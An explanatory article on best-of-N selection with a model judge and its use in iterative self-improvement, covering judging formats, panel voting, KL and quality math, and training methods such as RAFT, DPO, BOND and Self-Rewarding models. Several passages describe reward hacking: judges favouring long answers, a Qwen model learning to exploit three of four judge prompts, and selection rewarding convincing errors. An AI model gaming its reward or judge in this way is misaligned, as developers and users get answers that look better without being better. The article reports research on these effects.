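# Best-of-N selection with a model-based judge in iterative self-improvement

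## How best-of-N selection with a model judge works

Best-of-N selection is a way to get a better answer from a language model. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a judge rates them, and the system keeps the one with the highest rating. The judge could be a person, or a program that compares each answer with a known result. But people are slow and most questions have no known result, so developers often use another model as the judge. If they then train the first model on the winning answers and repeat the process, selection becomes a method of iterative self-improvement, and the model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards.

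The generator is the model that writes the N answers, which form the candidate pool. The judge may be a chat model prompted to grade answers, or it may be a reward model, which is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. Reward models are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Several judges whose verdicts are combined form a panel. The judge score is the number or rank used to select answers. It stands in for true quality, meaning whatever the developers want more of. To measure true quality, they need a check that the selection does not use, such as unit tests, known answers or human ratings.

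The method in its present form grew out of work on reward models between 2020 and 2022. Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to choose among summaries, and in 2021 OpenAI applied it to WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browsed the web to answer questions. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* (April 2022) reports that the best of 64 WebGPT answers beat a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts. Even choosing the best of 4 significantly increased human preference for the answers. The method, also called "reranking" or "rejection sampling", was already a common alternative to reinforcement learning when Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of taking such selection too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

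### One round on a single prompt

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in three steps: draw N answers independently from the generator, score each with the reward model, and return the answer with the highest score. Selection is useful only if the answers differ, and they usually do because a language model draws each word at random from a probability distribution.

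The middle step is more elaborate with prompted judges. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) illustrates this with a competition problem: count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours multiply to more than 20, treating rotations as different. One solution in the pool gives 8 because it leaves out the rotations. Another multiplies by the seven rotations and correctly gets 56. Five judges, each with a prompt about a different aspect of the work, compare the two solutions. Four pick the second solution, and the fifth, whose prompt is about units, finds no meaningful difference and abstains. The correct solution goes through to the next match, and in a pool of eight, one solution is left after seven matches.

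A system can return the winner to the user and discard the other samples. This leaves the generator's weights unchanged, but the system must generate and judge N samples for every request. An operator who finds that a large pool does harm can lower N. Alternatively, developers can train the generator on the winners, so that a single answer from the next version resembles the best of N from the last. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 2, whose developers fine-tuned the base model on best-of-N outputs. Other recipes train on pairs of winners and losers.

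A round is one pass of sampling, judging, selecting and, if the system includes training, updating the generator. A judge's error affects one answer at a time when the system only returns winners, but training on winners carries the error into the weights of the model that generates the next round's candidates.

### Judging formats and the number of calls

In the simplest format, the judge reads one answer at a time and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10, and the system sorts the answers by score. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) calls this pointwise rating and distinguishes it from pairwise ranking, where the judge reads two answers and picks one, and listwise ranking, where the judge orders the whole pool in a single reply.

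Scoring each answer separately takes N calls, which can all run at the same time. However, separate scores often tie because a prompted model uses only a few of the available numbers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and got about 20 distinct values. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 matched pairs of answers. When Landesberg showed the same model both answers and asked which was better, it declared a tie on only 3.9% of the pairs. If several answers tie for the top score, the choice among them is random. Reward models mostly avoid ties because they output a continuous number.

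The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes pairwise comparison as the most common format for comparing models and for producing training pairs. This format has position bias, meaning that some verdicts flip when the order of the two answers is reversed. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order. Guan and Du keep a verdict only if both orders agree and otherwise pick at random.

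The thorough way to use pairwise verdicts is a round-robin, which compares every answer with every other. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes one for choosing among candidate translations. The judge sees each pair in both orders, a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the translation with the highest total is chosen. The idea goes back to Ramon Llull, who proposed it for elections in the thirteenth century. Judging every pair in both orders takes N(N − 1) calls, which is manageable for 4 candidates (12 calls) but impractical for 64 (4,032 calls).

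A knockout tournament needs only N − 1 matches. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) pairs the answers at random, advances the winners and repeats until one is left. Matches within a round can run in parallel, but the rounds must run in sequence, so a pool of 16 takes four rounds. Alternatively, the judge can rank the whole list in one call, but it then has to consider all N answers at once, and two orderings are no longer enough to cancel position effects.

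| Format | Calls per judge | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | N | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Round-robin, both orders | N(N − 1) | 12 | 240 | 4,032 |
| Knockout, both orders | 2(N − 1) | 6 | 30 | 126 |
| Whole list | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A panel of m judges multiplies every entry by m. Calls also differ in length, since each pairwise call contains two answers. Guan and Du estimate that their knockout uses up to about four times as much input as separate verdicts.

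There is some evidence that the knockout's extra computation improves accuracy. Guan and Du kept the pool of eight answers, the judges and the aspects fixed, and changed only the format, from separate yes-or-no approvals to a knockout. When GPT-5-mini judged its own answers to 150 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, approvals gave 57.3% correct and the knockout 64.7%. Taking the most common answer, with no judge, gave 53.3%. When Gemini-2.5-Flash both answered and judged, approvals did worse than the most common answer (84.7% against 88.0%), and the knockout did only slightly better, at 90.0%, a difference of three problems. Yes-or-no approvals are also coarser than scores from 0 to 100, so this comparison probably makes the knockout look slightly better than it would against scores.

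A knockout can eliminate a good answer early. When Guan and Du redrew the bracket at random five times, their results changed little, because most problems had several correct answers in the pool. A lone correct answer among eight candidates is more vulnerable because it must win three matches in a row. The panels picked the correct solution in 78.4% to 92.3% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one, so if errors were independent across matches, a lone correct answer would win the knockout between 48% and 79% of the time.

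### Combining the verdicts of a panel

The choice of rule for combining judges can change the winner. Suppose three judges score three answers out of 10:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 6 | 5 | **7.0** | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Answer B | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6.3 | **7** | 4 | **4** |
| Answer C | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 6 | **6** | 3 |

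The mean picks A because of one very high score. Averaging is the natural choice when the judges' errors are independent, because they partly cancel. It offers little protection when a single judge is badly wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that if one reward model in the group overrates an answer, optimising the mean can still exploit that model. The mean also gives more weight to judges whose scores spread widely, unless the scores are first put on a common scale.

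Majority voting picks B because two of the three judges ranked it first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this rule to pairwise verdicts and treats a unanimous panel of three as high confidence and a 2–1 split as medium. When judges give scores instead, the panel can take the median, which one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot move far. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultation, uses the median of three judges' scores. Using the mean instead would have changed more than half of the three-judge scores by over 0.05 on the two parts of its rubric that require the most professional judgment.

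Ranking answers by their minimum score selects C, which no judge put first but none disliked. This guards against overrating as long as at least one judge scores the answer accurately, but it lets the harshest judge decide. A softer version penalizes disagreement by subtracting the variance of the scores, multiplied by a constant, from their mean. In this example, any constant above 0.15 changes the choice from A to C.

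A Borda count uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes. With n candidates, each judge gives n − r points to the answer at rank r, and B wins with 4. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) lists a known flaw of the method, which is that adding or removing a candidate can change every total. If two weak answers are added, and Judge 1 places them between C and B while the other judges place them last, the totals become 8 for A, 8 for B and 9 for C. C now wins, even though every judge still ranks A, B and C in the same order relative to each other as before.

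### What selection does to the judge score

If scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, the best of N answers scores higher than a fresh sample with probability N/(N + 1), which is 80% at N = 4 and 94% at N = 16. This is because each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score, so the fresh one has it with probability 1/(N + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that when ties are possible and count as half a win, the win rate cannot exceed N/(N + 1).

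That argument doesn't depend on the answers' true quality. Scores computed from a meaningless code hidden in the text would produce the same 80%. A developer might report that best-of-4 winners beat ordinary answers 80% of the time, according to the judge that chose them. This result follows from the arithmetic of selection, whether or not the winners are better.

Let u be an answer's position, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), in the judge's ordering of everything the generator might write for the prompt. Fresh answers are spread evenly over u. By the same reasoning as before, the winner's u has density N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. At N = 4, half of all winners come from the top 16% of the ordering, and at N = 64, half come from roughly the top 1%. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this density to derive the winner's expected true quality, which is the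 integral of Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) from 0 to 1, where Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at position u. Rescaling the judge's scores doesn't affect the result as long as their order stays the same.

How far has selection moved the generator? The standard measure is KL divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability under selection divided by its probability under the generator, and average this over the answers that selection returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Here the ratio is N·u^(N−1), so the average is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u, and for the winner the average of log u is −1/N. Hence

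KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which comes to 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 3.17 at N = 64. The growth is logarithmic, so best-of-N makes small moves. OpenAI reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation before true quality began to fall, and best-of-N would need a pool of around 60,000 to go as far.

Gao and colleagues take the formula from the 2020 summarisation paper and use it as an equality. The equality holds if the score is a fixed function of the answer, no two answers share a score, and no single answer has any appreciable probability. Beirami and colleagues prove that in general the formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a generator outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a judge scores 1 higher. Selection can at most return 1 every time, so the shift never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N gets, whereas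 the formula already gives 1.84 nats at N = 16.

For long answers, the formula's error is negligible. It is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely answer, so with δ at one in a million and N = 16, the error is less than 0.0005 nats. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", where the generator often gives the same answer, the formula already overestimates the shift noticeably at around 20 samples. Random tie-breaking and randomness in the judge's output also make the real shift smaller than the formula predicts.

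### What selection does to true quality

For a rough estimate of the real gain, suppose that judge score and true quality are jointly normal across answers to the same prompt, with correlation r. A correlation over a whole dataset is unsuitable because it can arise just from the judge giving high scores on easy prompts, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to a hard one.

Measure both variables in standard deviations from their averages for the prompt. An answer with score s then has expected quality r·s, which is the ordinary regression line. The winner's score is the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, whose expected value is k_N. Selection looks only at the score, so the regression line still holds for the winner, and

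expected true gain = r · k_N standard deviations of quality.

No simple formula gives k_N for every N, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values of 1.03 at N = 4, 1.77 at N = 16 and 2.34 at N = 64.

| | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge (r = 1) | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| r = 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.41 | 1.87 |
| r = 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

The best of 4 candidates lands on average at about the 62nd percentile of the generator's own answers with a weak judge (r = 0.3) and at about the 79th with a strong one (r = 0.8). Increasing the pool from 4 to 16 with the weak judge adds 0.22 standard deviations, while keeping 4 candidates and switching to the strong judge adds 0.51. The weak judge would have to choose from about 200 candidates to match the strong judge's result with 4. At N = 4, the winner beats a fresh answer 80% of the time by either judge's scores,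 but on true quality it does so about 74% of the time with the strong judge and about 59% with the weak one.

Landesberg measured a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 for GPT-5 judging four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In the normal model, a judge with correlation r captures a share r of the gain from perfect selection, whatever the pool size. The predicted share here is therefore 27%, but the measured share was 21.0%. Ties probably explain part of the shortfall, since at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of the prompts.

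The KL divergence from the model's original output distribution limits how much selection can raise average quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a shift of K nats can raise its average by at most σ√(2K). At N = 16, this limit is 1.92 standard deviations. Selection with a perfect judge raises the average by 1.77, so best-of-N wastes little of the shift. With a poor judge, most of the shift changes something other than quality.

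How well the normal assumption holds depends on the task. Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on the verdicts of a much larger one and found that a law derived from choosing among normal variables with noisy comparisons fitted the results with R² between 97% and 99%. However, their measure of true quality was also a model's score. When an answer is either right or wrong, quality cannot be normally distributed, and a generator that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points. The integral over Q(u) still applies in that case, but Q has to be measured.

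### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Best-of-N selection makes the judge score a target. Reward hacking occurs when that score rises but true quality stays the same or falls. For example, a judge that slightly favors long answers will occasionally choose a longer answer over a better one among four candidates. Among 64, it has many more long answers to choose from, and training on the winners would teach the generator to write them. Gui and colleagues use the term "inference-time reward hacking" for cases where increasing N alone lowers true quality, without any change to model weights.

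A mild form of this occurs in the normal model. If the judge score is true quality plus independent noise, as Gao and colleagues model it, the fraction of a winner's apparent advantage that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score, which is r². That fraction is 64% at r = 0.8 and 9% at r = 0.3. The rest is the amount by which the score overstates the winner's true quality. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean.

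In this model, true quality never falls as long as r is positive, because r·k_N keeps growing with N, though ever more slowly. Gao and colleagues did see quality fall in their experiments, which used a large reward model in place of human raters. That model's score rose and then declined, while the score being optimised kept rising. Independent normal noise cannot produce this decline, which requires the judge's errors to be concentrated among the answers it rates highest.

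## The case that selection by a judge improves a model

In the normal model, selection raises average quality whenever the within-prompt correlation is positive, even if the judge is wrong about many individual answers. Proponents of judge-based selection argue that language models usually meet this requirement, even when they judge their own answers, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one.

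Sudoku is a standard example of a problem whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Checking a completed grid takes one look at each row, column and box, but filling it in can take a long search. A language model has a similar difficulty because it writes one word at a time, and an early mistake usually stays in the answer. A judge reads the finished text, where the mistake may be easy to spot.

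When the same model generates and judges the answers, selection can improve its typical answer without adding knowledge. By the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, a model cannot gain information by training on its own output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, but argue that a model already contains knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. For example, a model can easily compute the probability of any given answer, but finding its most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model. Selection uses computation to search for the most probable answer.

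### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a measure of how much a judge's verdicts are worth. Let J(f) be the average true quality of answers from a generator f. A judge g gives each answer a weight w, for instance 1 if the score passes a threshold and 0 if it does not. Multiplying every answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, produces a new distribution f[w]. The generation-verification gap is the difference in average quality:

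gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct and 18 wrong, so 64% of the accepted answers are correct, 24 percentage points above the generator's own rate. Training on the accepted answers would therefore be much better than training on all of them, even though the judge makes many mistakes.

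For a single prompt, the gap equals the covariance between weight and quality, divided by the average weight. It is therefore positive exactly when better answers tend to get higher weights, whether or not quality is normally distributed. In best-of-N, the weight is N·u^(N−1), which averages 1, so the gap equals the covariance.

Because strong generators have less room to improve, Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the largest possible improvement. In the example above, the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%.

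Self-improvement then requires that the generator's answers vary in quality, that the judge have a positive gap, and that training closely reproduce the selected distribution. If training loses at most ε of the selected answers' quality, the next model improves by at least the gap minus ε.

To measure the gap, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per prompt from Qwen, Llama and Yi models and had each model grade its own answers. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every grading method, while medium and large models had one whenever they reasoned before grading. When they reasoned and then gave scores from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute. The absolute gains for Qwen-2 72B were modest, at 2.1 to 2.5 points depending on the grading method. When Song and colleagues paired different models, a stronger judge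 increased the gap and a stronger generator reduced it, probably because a strong generator's errors are harder to detect.

The gain from filtering depended heavily on the task. On 4-by-4 sudoku, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of puzzles, and filtering by its own verdicts raised this by 17 points, to about 26%. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, even though checking a sudoku is easy in principle. On trivia questions, filtering gained less than one point at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A model that never learned a fact has little basis for checking an answer that depends on it. Verification is therefore easier than generation only for some combinations of model and task, and developers have to measure whether this holds for theirs.

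### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as sharpening, which means shifting a model's probability towards the answers with the highest self-reward. A self-reward is any score that the model can compute for its own answers. Sharpening improves true quality if the highest-scoring answers are also the best ones, which the definition does not guarantee.

Their theorems use the simplest self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. A model counts as (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives the top-scoring answer a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Sharpening doesn't have to be complete, because once the top answer has a probability above one half, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, is certain to return it.

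The main condition is coverage. If the original model gives the top answer to prompt x a probability p(x), the coverage coefficient is

C = average over prompts of 1/p(x).

An answer with a probability of 1% takes about 100 samples to appear, so if that probability is typical, C is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on best-of-N winners produces a sharpened model when N is on the order of C/ε, multiplied by a factor that depends on δ. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples and scores answers can succeed with fewer than about C/ε² samples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for the complexity of the model class. Fine-tuning on winners comes close to this bound.

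They then tested the idea by choosing the answer with the highest log-probability from 50 samples. This beat ordinary random sampling for every combination of model and task. It also beat greedy decoding, a stronger baseline, on at least one dataset for each model, but not in every case. The gains usually levelled off by 10 or 20 samples. Accuracy sometimes fell with more candidates, partly because short answers have higher probabilities and leave less room for reasoning.

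Fine-tuning on the selected responses transferred some of the gain to the model's weights. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, improved over its original greedy accuracy by 19.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 1.8% on the easier GSM8K problems. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes repeated rounds of training in which the reward is the current model's log-probability. The exact solution for one round raises each answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1, where β controls how far training may move the model. With β = 1, probabilities of 60% and 40% for two answers become 69% and 31%, which is an improvement only if the first answer is better.

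A prompted judge also fits the definition, since its score can serve as the self-reward, but Huang and colleagues did not test one. The evidence that prompted judges can improve a model comes from training experiments.

### How winners become training data

The simplest way to train on a pool of scored answers is to keep only the best one. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) take a batch of 2,048 prompts, sample K answers to each, and use a reward model to pick the best of the K. They fine-tune the generator on these answers as if people had written them, then repeat the process with the updated generator until the reward stops rising.

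RAFT applied best-of-K selection to LLaMA-7B, after fine-tuning it on replies that people had preferred in a dialogue dataset. With K = 32, the average reward on new prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.29. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 2.08. The same reward model selected RAFT's training data and measured the increase, so the increase alone is weak evidence of better quality. Human evaluation provides better evidence. Over 100 prompts, evaluators preferred the RAFT model 66 times and the PPO model 14 times. Against another PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, they preferred the RAFT model 44 times to 32.

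Training did not reproduce the full gain from selection. With K = 8, a single answer from the final model scored 2.14 on average, whereas the best of 8 answers from the starting model scored 2.48.

Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) has a similar structure. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a simplified version that alternates between two steps. The Generate step samples answers from the current model, and the Improve step trains the model on those answers according to their reward.

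Like the fine-tuning of Llama 2, these methods make no use of the rejected answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs, typically the best and worst answers in the pool. For a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻, it minimises

−log σ( β·[ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the winner gains probability relative to the loser, compared with the frozen copy. *AIPO* (2024) gives the example of Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, whose developers sampled several answers per prompt, ranked them with a separate reward model and trained on the top and bottom ones. In the iterative version, each round draws its pool from the latest model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) therefore classes iterative DPO as an on-policy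 method, meaning that the model learns from its own current answers.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to make a single sample behave like the best of N. This means matching the model's distribution to that of the selected answers, and KL divergence can measure the mismatch in two ways. The first penalises the model for giving too little probability to answers that selection would return. Fine-tuning on winners minimises this measure, but can leave the model's probability spread too widely across answers. The second penalises the model for giving too much probability to answers that selection would rarely return, and minimising it can narrow the model to a few safe answers. BOND minimises a weighted sum of the two, which reduced both measures on a summarisation task with N = 8.

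Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-N selection is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning. The reward is log u, where u is the answer's position in the judge's ordering, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the weight of the KL penalty is 1/(N − 1). A larger pool therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. Because log u is steep near 0 and almost flat near 1, the method does more to avoid bad answers than to find excellent ones.

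Repeated selection from a small pool can match a single selection from a much larger one. Taking the best of N from a model that already produces best-of-N answers is the same as taking the best of N² from the original. Three rounds with four candidates are therefore equivalent to the best of 64, if training is exact and the judge does not change. The practical version of BOND uses only two candidates at a time and compares the model with a slowly moving average of its own earlier weights.

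In the last approach, developers use the judge's score directly as the reward for reinforcement learning. The algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common choice, subtracts the pool's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the pool's standard deviation. Every candidate then contributes to the update, including those with middling scores.

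### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In all of these methods, the judge can be a separate, frozen model, which may eventually limit how much the generator improves. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024) proposed using one model for both roles, so that training could improve the judge along with the generator.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of prompts and answers, plus 1,630 examples of grading. An earlier version of the model wrote the grading examples, and they kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. The result was the first model, M1. A fixed Llama 2 chat model then wrote new prompts, and M1 sampled four answers to each.

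M1 graded these answers with a prompt that awards up to five points, one at a time, in this order: for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, usefully answering the basic question, being clear and well organised, and showing expert quality with nothing superfluous. The judge writes a short justification before giving the total. M1 graded each answer three times. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, dropped ties, and used DPO on 3,964 pairs to train M2. M2 then generated and graded 6,942 pairs to train M3. The three "iterations" in the results therefore include two rounds of selection.

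| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions also judged by GPT-4, M3 finished above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and one version of GPT-4, all commercial models of the time. However, the average answer became 2.3 times longer from M1 to M3, and a judge can favour an answer for its length alone. The researchers therefore also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. Later models again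 won more often.

The models gained little on mathematics and logical reasoning, however, and their accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has, which is consistent with the idea of sharpening. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later adapted the approach to mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

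The model's judging also improved. Before it had seen any grading examples, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Training on grading examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added three more points without any new grading examples. Most of the improvement therefore came from data that people had ranked. Agreement also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The untrained judge reached 65.1% with the additive five-point prompt but only 26.6% with one that described five levels of quality.

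Training on pairs helped in these experiments, but training on winners alone did not. The researchers used Claude 2's verdicts on 253 validation prompts to decide when to stop training, so external models had some influence.

### Later experiments with self-judging

Mathematical tasks allow a more convincing test, because a program can check whether self-judged training produces more correct answers. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, using a method called RLSR. The judge sees the question and the final answer, without surrounding commentary or a reference solution, and replies "correct" or "incorrect". GRPO uses this verdict as its reward, and the judge's weights stay fixed.

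Their first task was Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen 2.5 7B judged its own attempts under four different prompts. It learned to exploit three of them, but with the most explicit prompt it improved by about 20% over the baseline, roughly as much as when a program supplied the reward. On a set of simple integration problems, the judge accepted around 10% of wrong answers and rejected around 10% of correct ones, but the generator still improved. The definition of the gap helps explain why. If a generator is right 54% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, then 91% of the accepted answers are correct.

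For a harder test, Simonds and colleagues used the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee. Qwen 2.5 7B trained on 9,000 practice problems that a language model had generated, and it judged its own solutions. It reached 43% on the exam, which the researchers describe as an 8% improvement over the base model, and then levelled off. GPT-4o scored 42%, which is practically equal on an exam with only 20 problems.

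A second experiment on the same exam supports the argument from verification more clearly. The generator was a stronger version of Qwen that scored 50% before training, and the judge was GPT-4o, which scored 42%. After training on GPT-4o's verdicts, the generator scored 67%, and it was still improving when the researchers stopped training because of the cost. A generator can therefore learn from a judge's verdicts to solve problems that the judge cannot reliably solve, at least where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

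Most writing tasks have no correct answer to check, so *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) relies on comparisons, on the grounds that models pick the better of two answers more reliably than they assign scores. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a prompt and compares each of the six possible pairs four times, reversing the order in half of the comparisons. Each answer's reward is based on its share of wins (the Copeland method). To discourage long answers, SERL counts a comparison only if the two lengths differ by less than about 20%, and it gives shorter winners a larger reward. SERL also rewards the judge whenever a verdict agrees with the overall ranking, so GRPO trains the model as writer and judge together.

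After a few dozen training steps, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. This version of the win rate corrects for the advantage of longer answers. Ou and colleagues trained the same model with other self-improvement methods as well:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 52.37% |
| Self-Rewarding | 51.29% |
| Online DPO with self-judging | 54.07% |
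| Meta-Rewarding | 54.73% |
| SERL | 59.90% |

The Self-Rewarding method did slightly worse than no training. Ou and colleagues had left out its initial fine-tuning on human-written examples to keep external data out of the comparison. This suggests that the examples mattered in the original experiment, although Qwen3-8B also starts out much stronger than the Llama 2 base model and has less room to improve. SERL's advantage depended on the task. With GPT-4o as the judge, its win rate was 59.5% against Self-Rewarding on summaries, but only 50.5% against online DPO in creative writing. AlpacaEval also relies on a model's verdicts, so these results are weaker evidence than checked answers to integration problems.

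Judges can also supplement an existing verifier. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds a model's pairwise ranking of its own attempts at software tasks to the verifier's reward. The ranking distinguishes between attempts that the verifier scores equally. Two alternatives that need less computation, ranking the whole group at once and grading each attempt against fixed criteria, brought no clear improvement in preliminary experiments. Fixed criteria can also become outdated as the generator changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses this by deriving new criteria from comparisons during training. It reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written criteria alone, on benchmarks that include GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

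### Use in released models

Google DeepMind has used judge-based selection in released models, fine-tuning Gemma 1.1 and versions of RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma with BOND. Sessa and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 did better than Mistral 7B v0.2 in safety and instruction following, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of BOND. In a direct comparison on Gemma 7B, BOND achieved a higher reward than standard reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence, though this was again the reward it had optimised.

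The Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes two uses of judges in training its K2 model, released in 2025. First, a judge filters simulated conversations in which an agent uses software tools, keeping only those that meet the task's criteria. Second, K2 acts as its own critic on tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report. Nain explains in *Kimi K2* that the developers initially trained the critic on preference data. K2 then writes several responses to a prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs against a set of criteria. Training on tasks with checkable answers keeps updating the critic, which gives it a source of correction that a purely self-judged loop lacks. K2's benchmark results reflect its whole training process, so they do not show how much self-criticism contributed.

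### Limits that proponents accept

The gains shrink with repetition. Yuan and colleagues expected their improvement to level off in realistic settings, and Song and colleagues measured the effect by running repeated self-improvement on GSM8K problems with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The generation-verification gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. Part of the first round's improvement was superficial, because the 7B and 14B models gained more than the gap predicted by learning to put their answers in the required format.

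As the models improved, their answers became less varied. Song and colleagues found that, from round to round, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose when the models had a few tries but fell when they had many. They suggest that the judge fails to recognise some rare correct answers and that training then removes them. Simonds and colleagues attribute their own plateau to the fixed judge and propose updating it together with the generator. SERL and Meta-Rewarding both do this, and Meta-Rewarding adds a third role for judging the judgements.

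Selection also cannot return an answer that the generator never samples, even with a perfect judge. If a correct answer has a probability of 1%, a pool of 16 contains it about 15% of the time and a pool of 64 about 47% of the time. Repeated rounds of selection and training can make a rare answer more likely. With a perfect judge, and training that exactly reproduces the distribution of selected answers, three rounds with four candidates each would raise the probability from 1% to about 4%, then 15%, then 47%. These rounds would not help if the generator gave the answer zero probability.

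Coverage can be very poor for long answers, since in the worst case the number of samples required grows exponentially with length. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can avoid this growth in theory if it deliberately explores unfamiliar answers. Their proof requires a clear margin between the best answer and the second best, and their example of an exponential reduction uses a class of models much simpler than real language models.

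## The case that selection by a judge rewards convincing errors

A judge without the correct answer can only assess how right a candidate looks, so selection filters out only the errors that look wrong. The convincing errors remain, and training on the winners teaches the generator to write more of them. In the normal model, the judge's mistakes were random noise, which slowed improvement but never reversed it. Critics of judge-based selection argue that the mistakes follow a pattern that a generator can learn.

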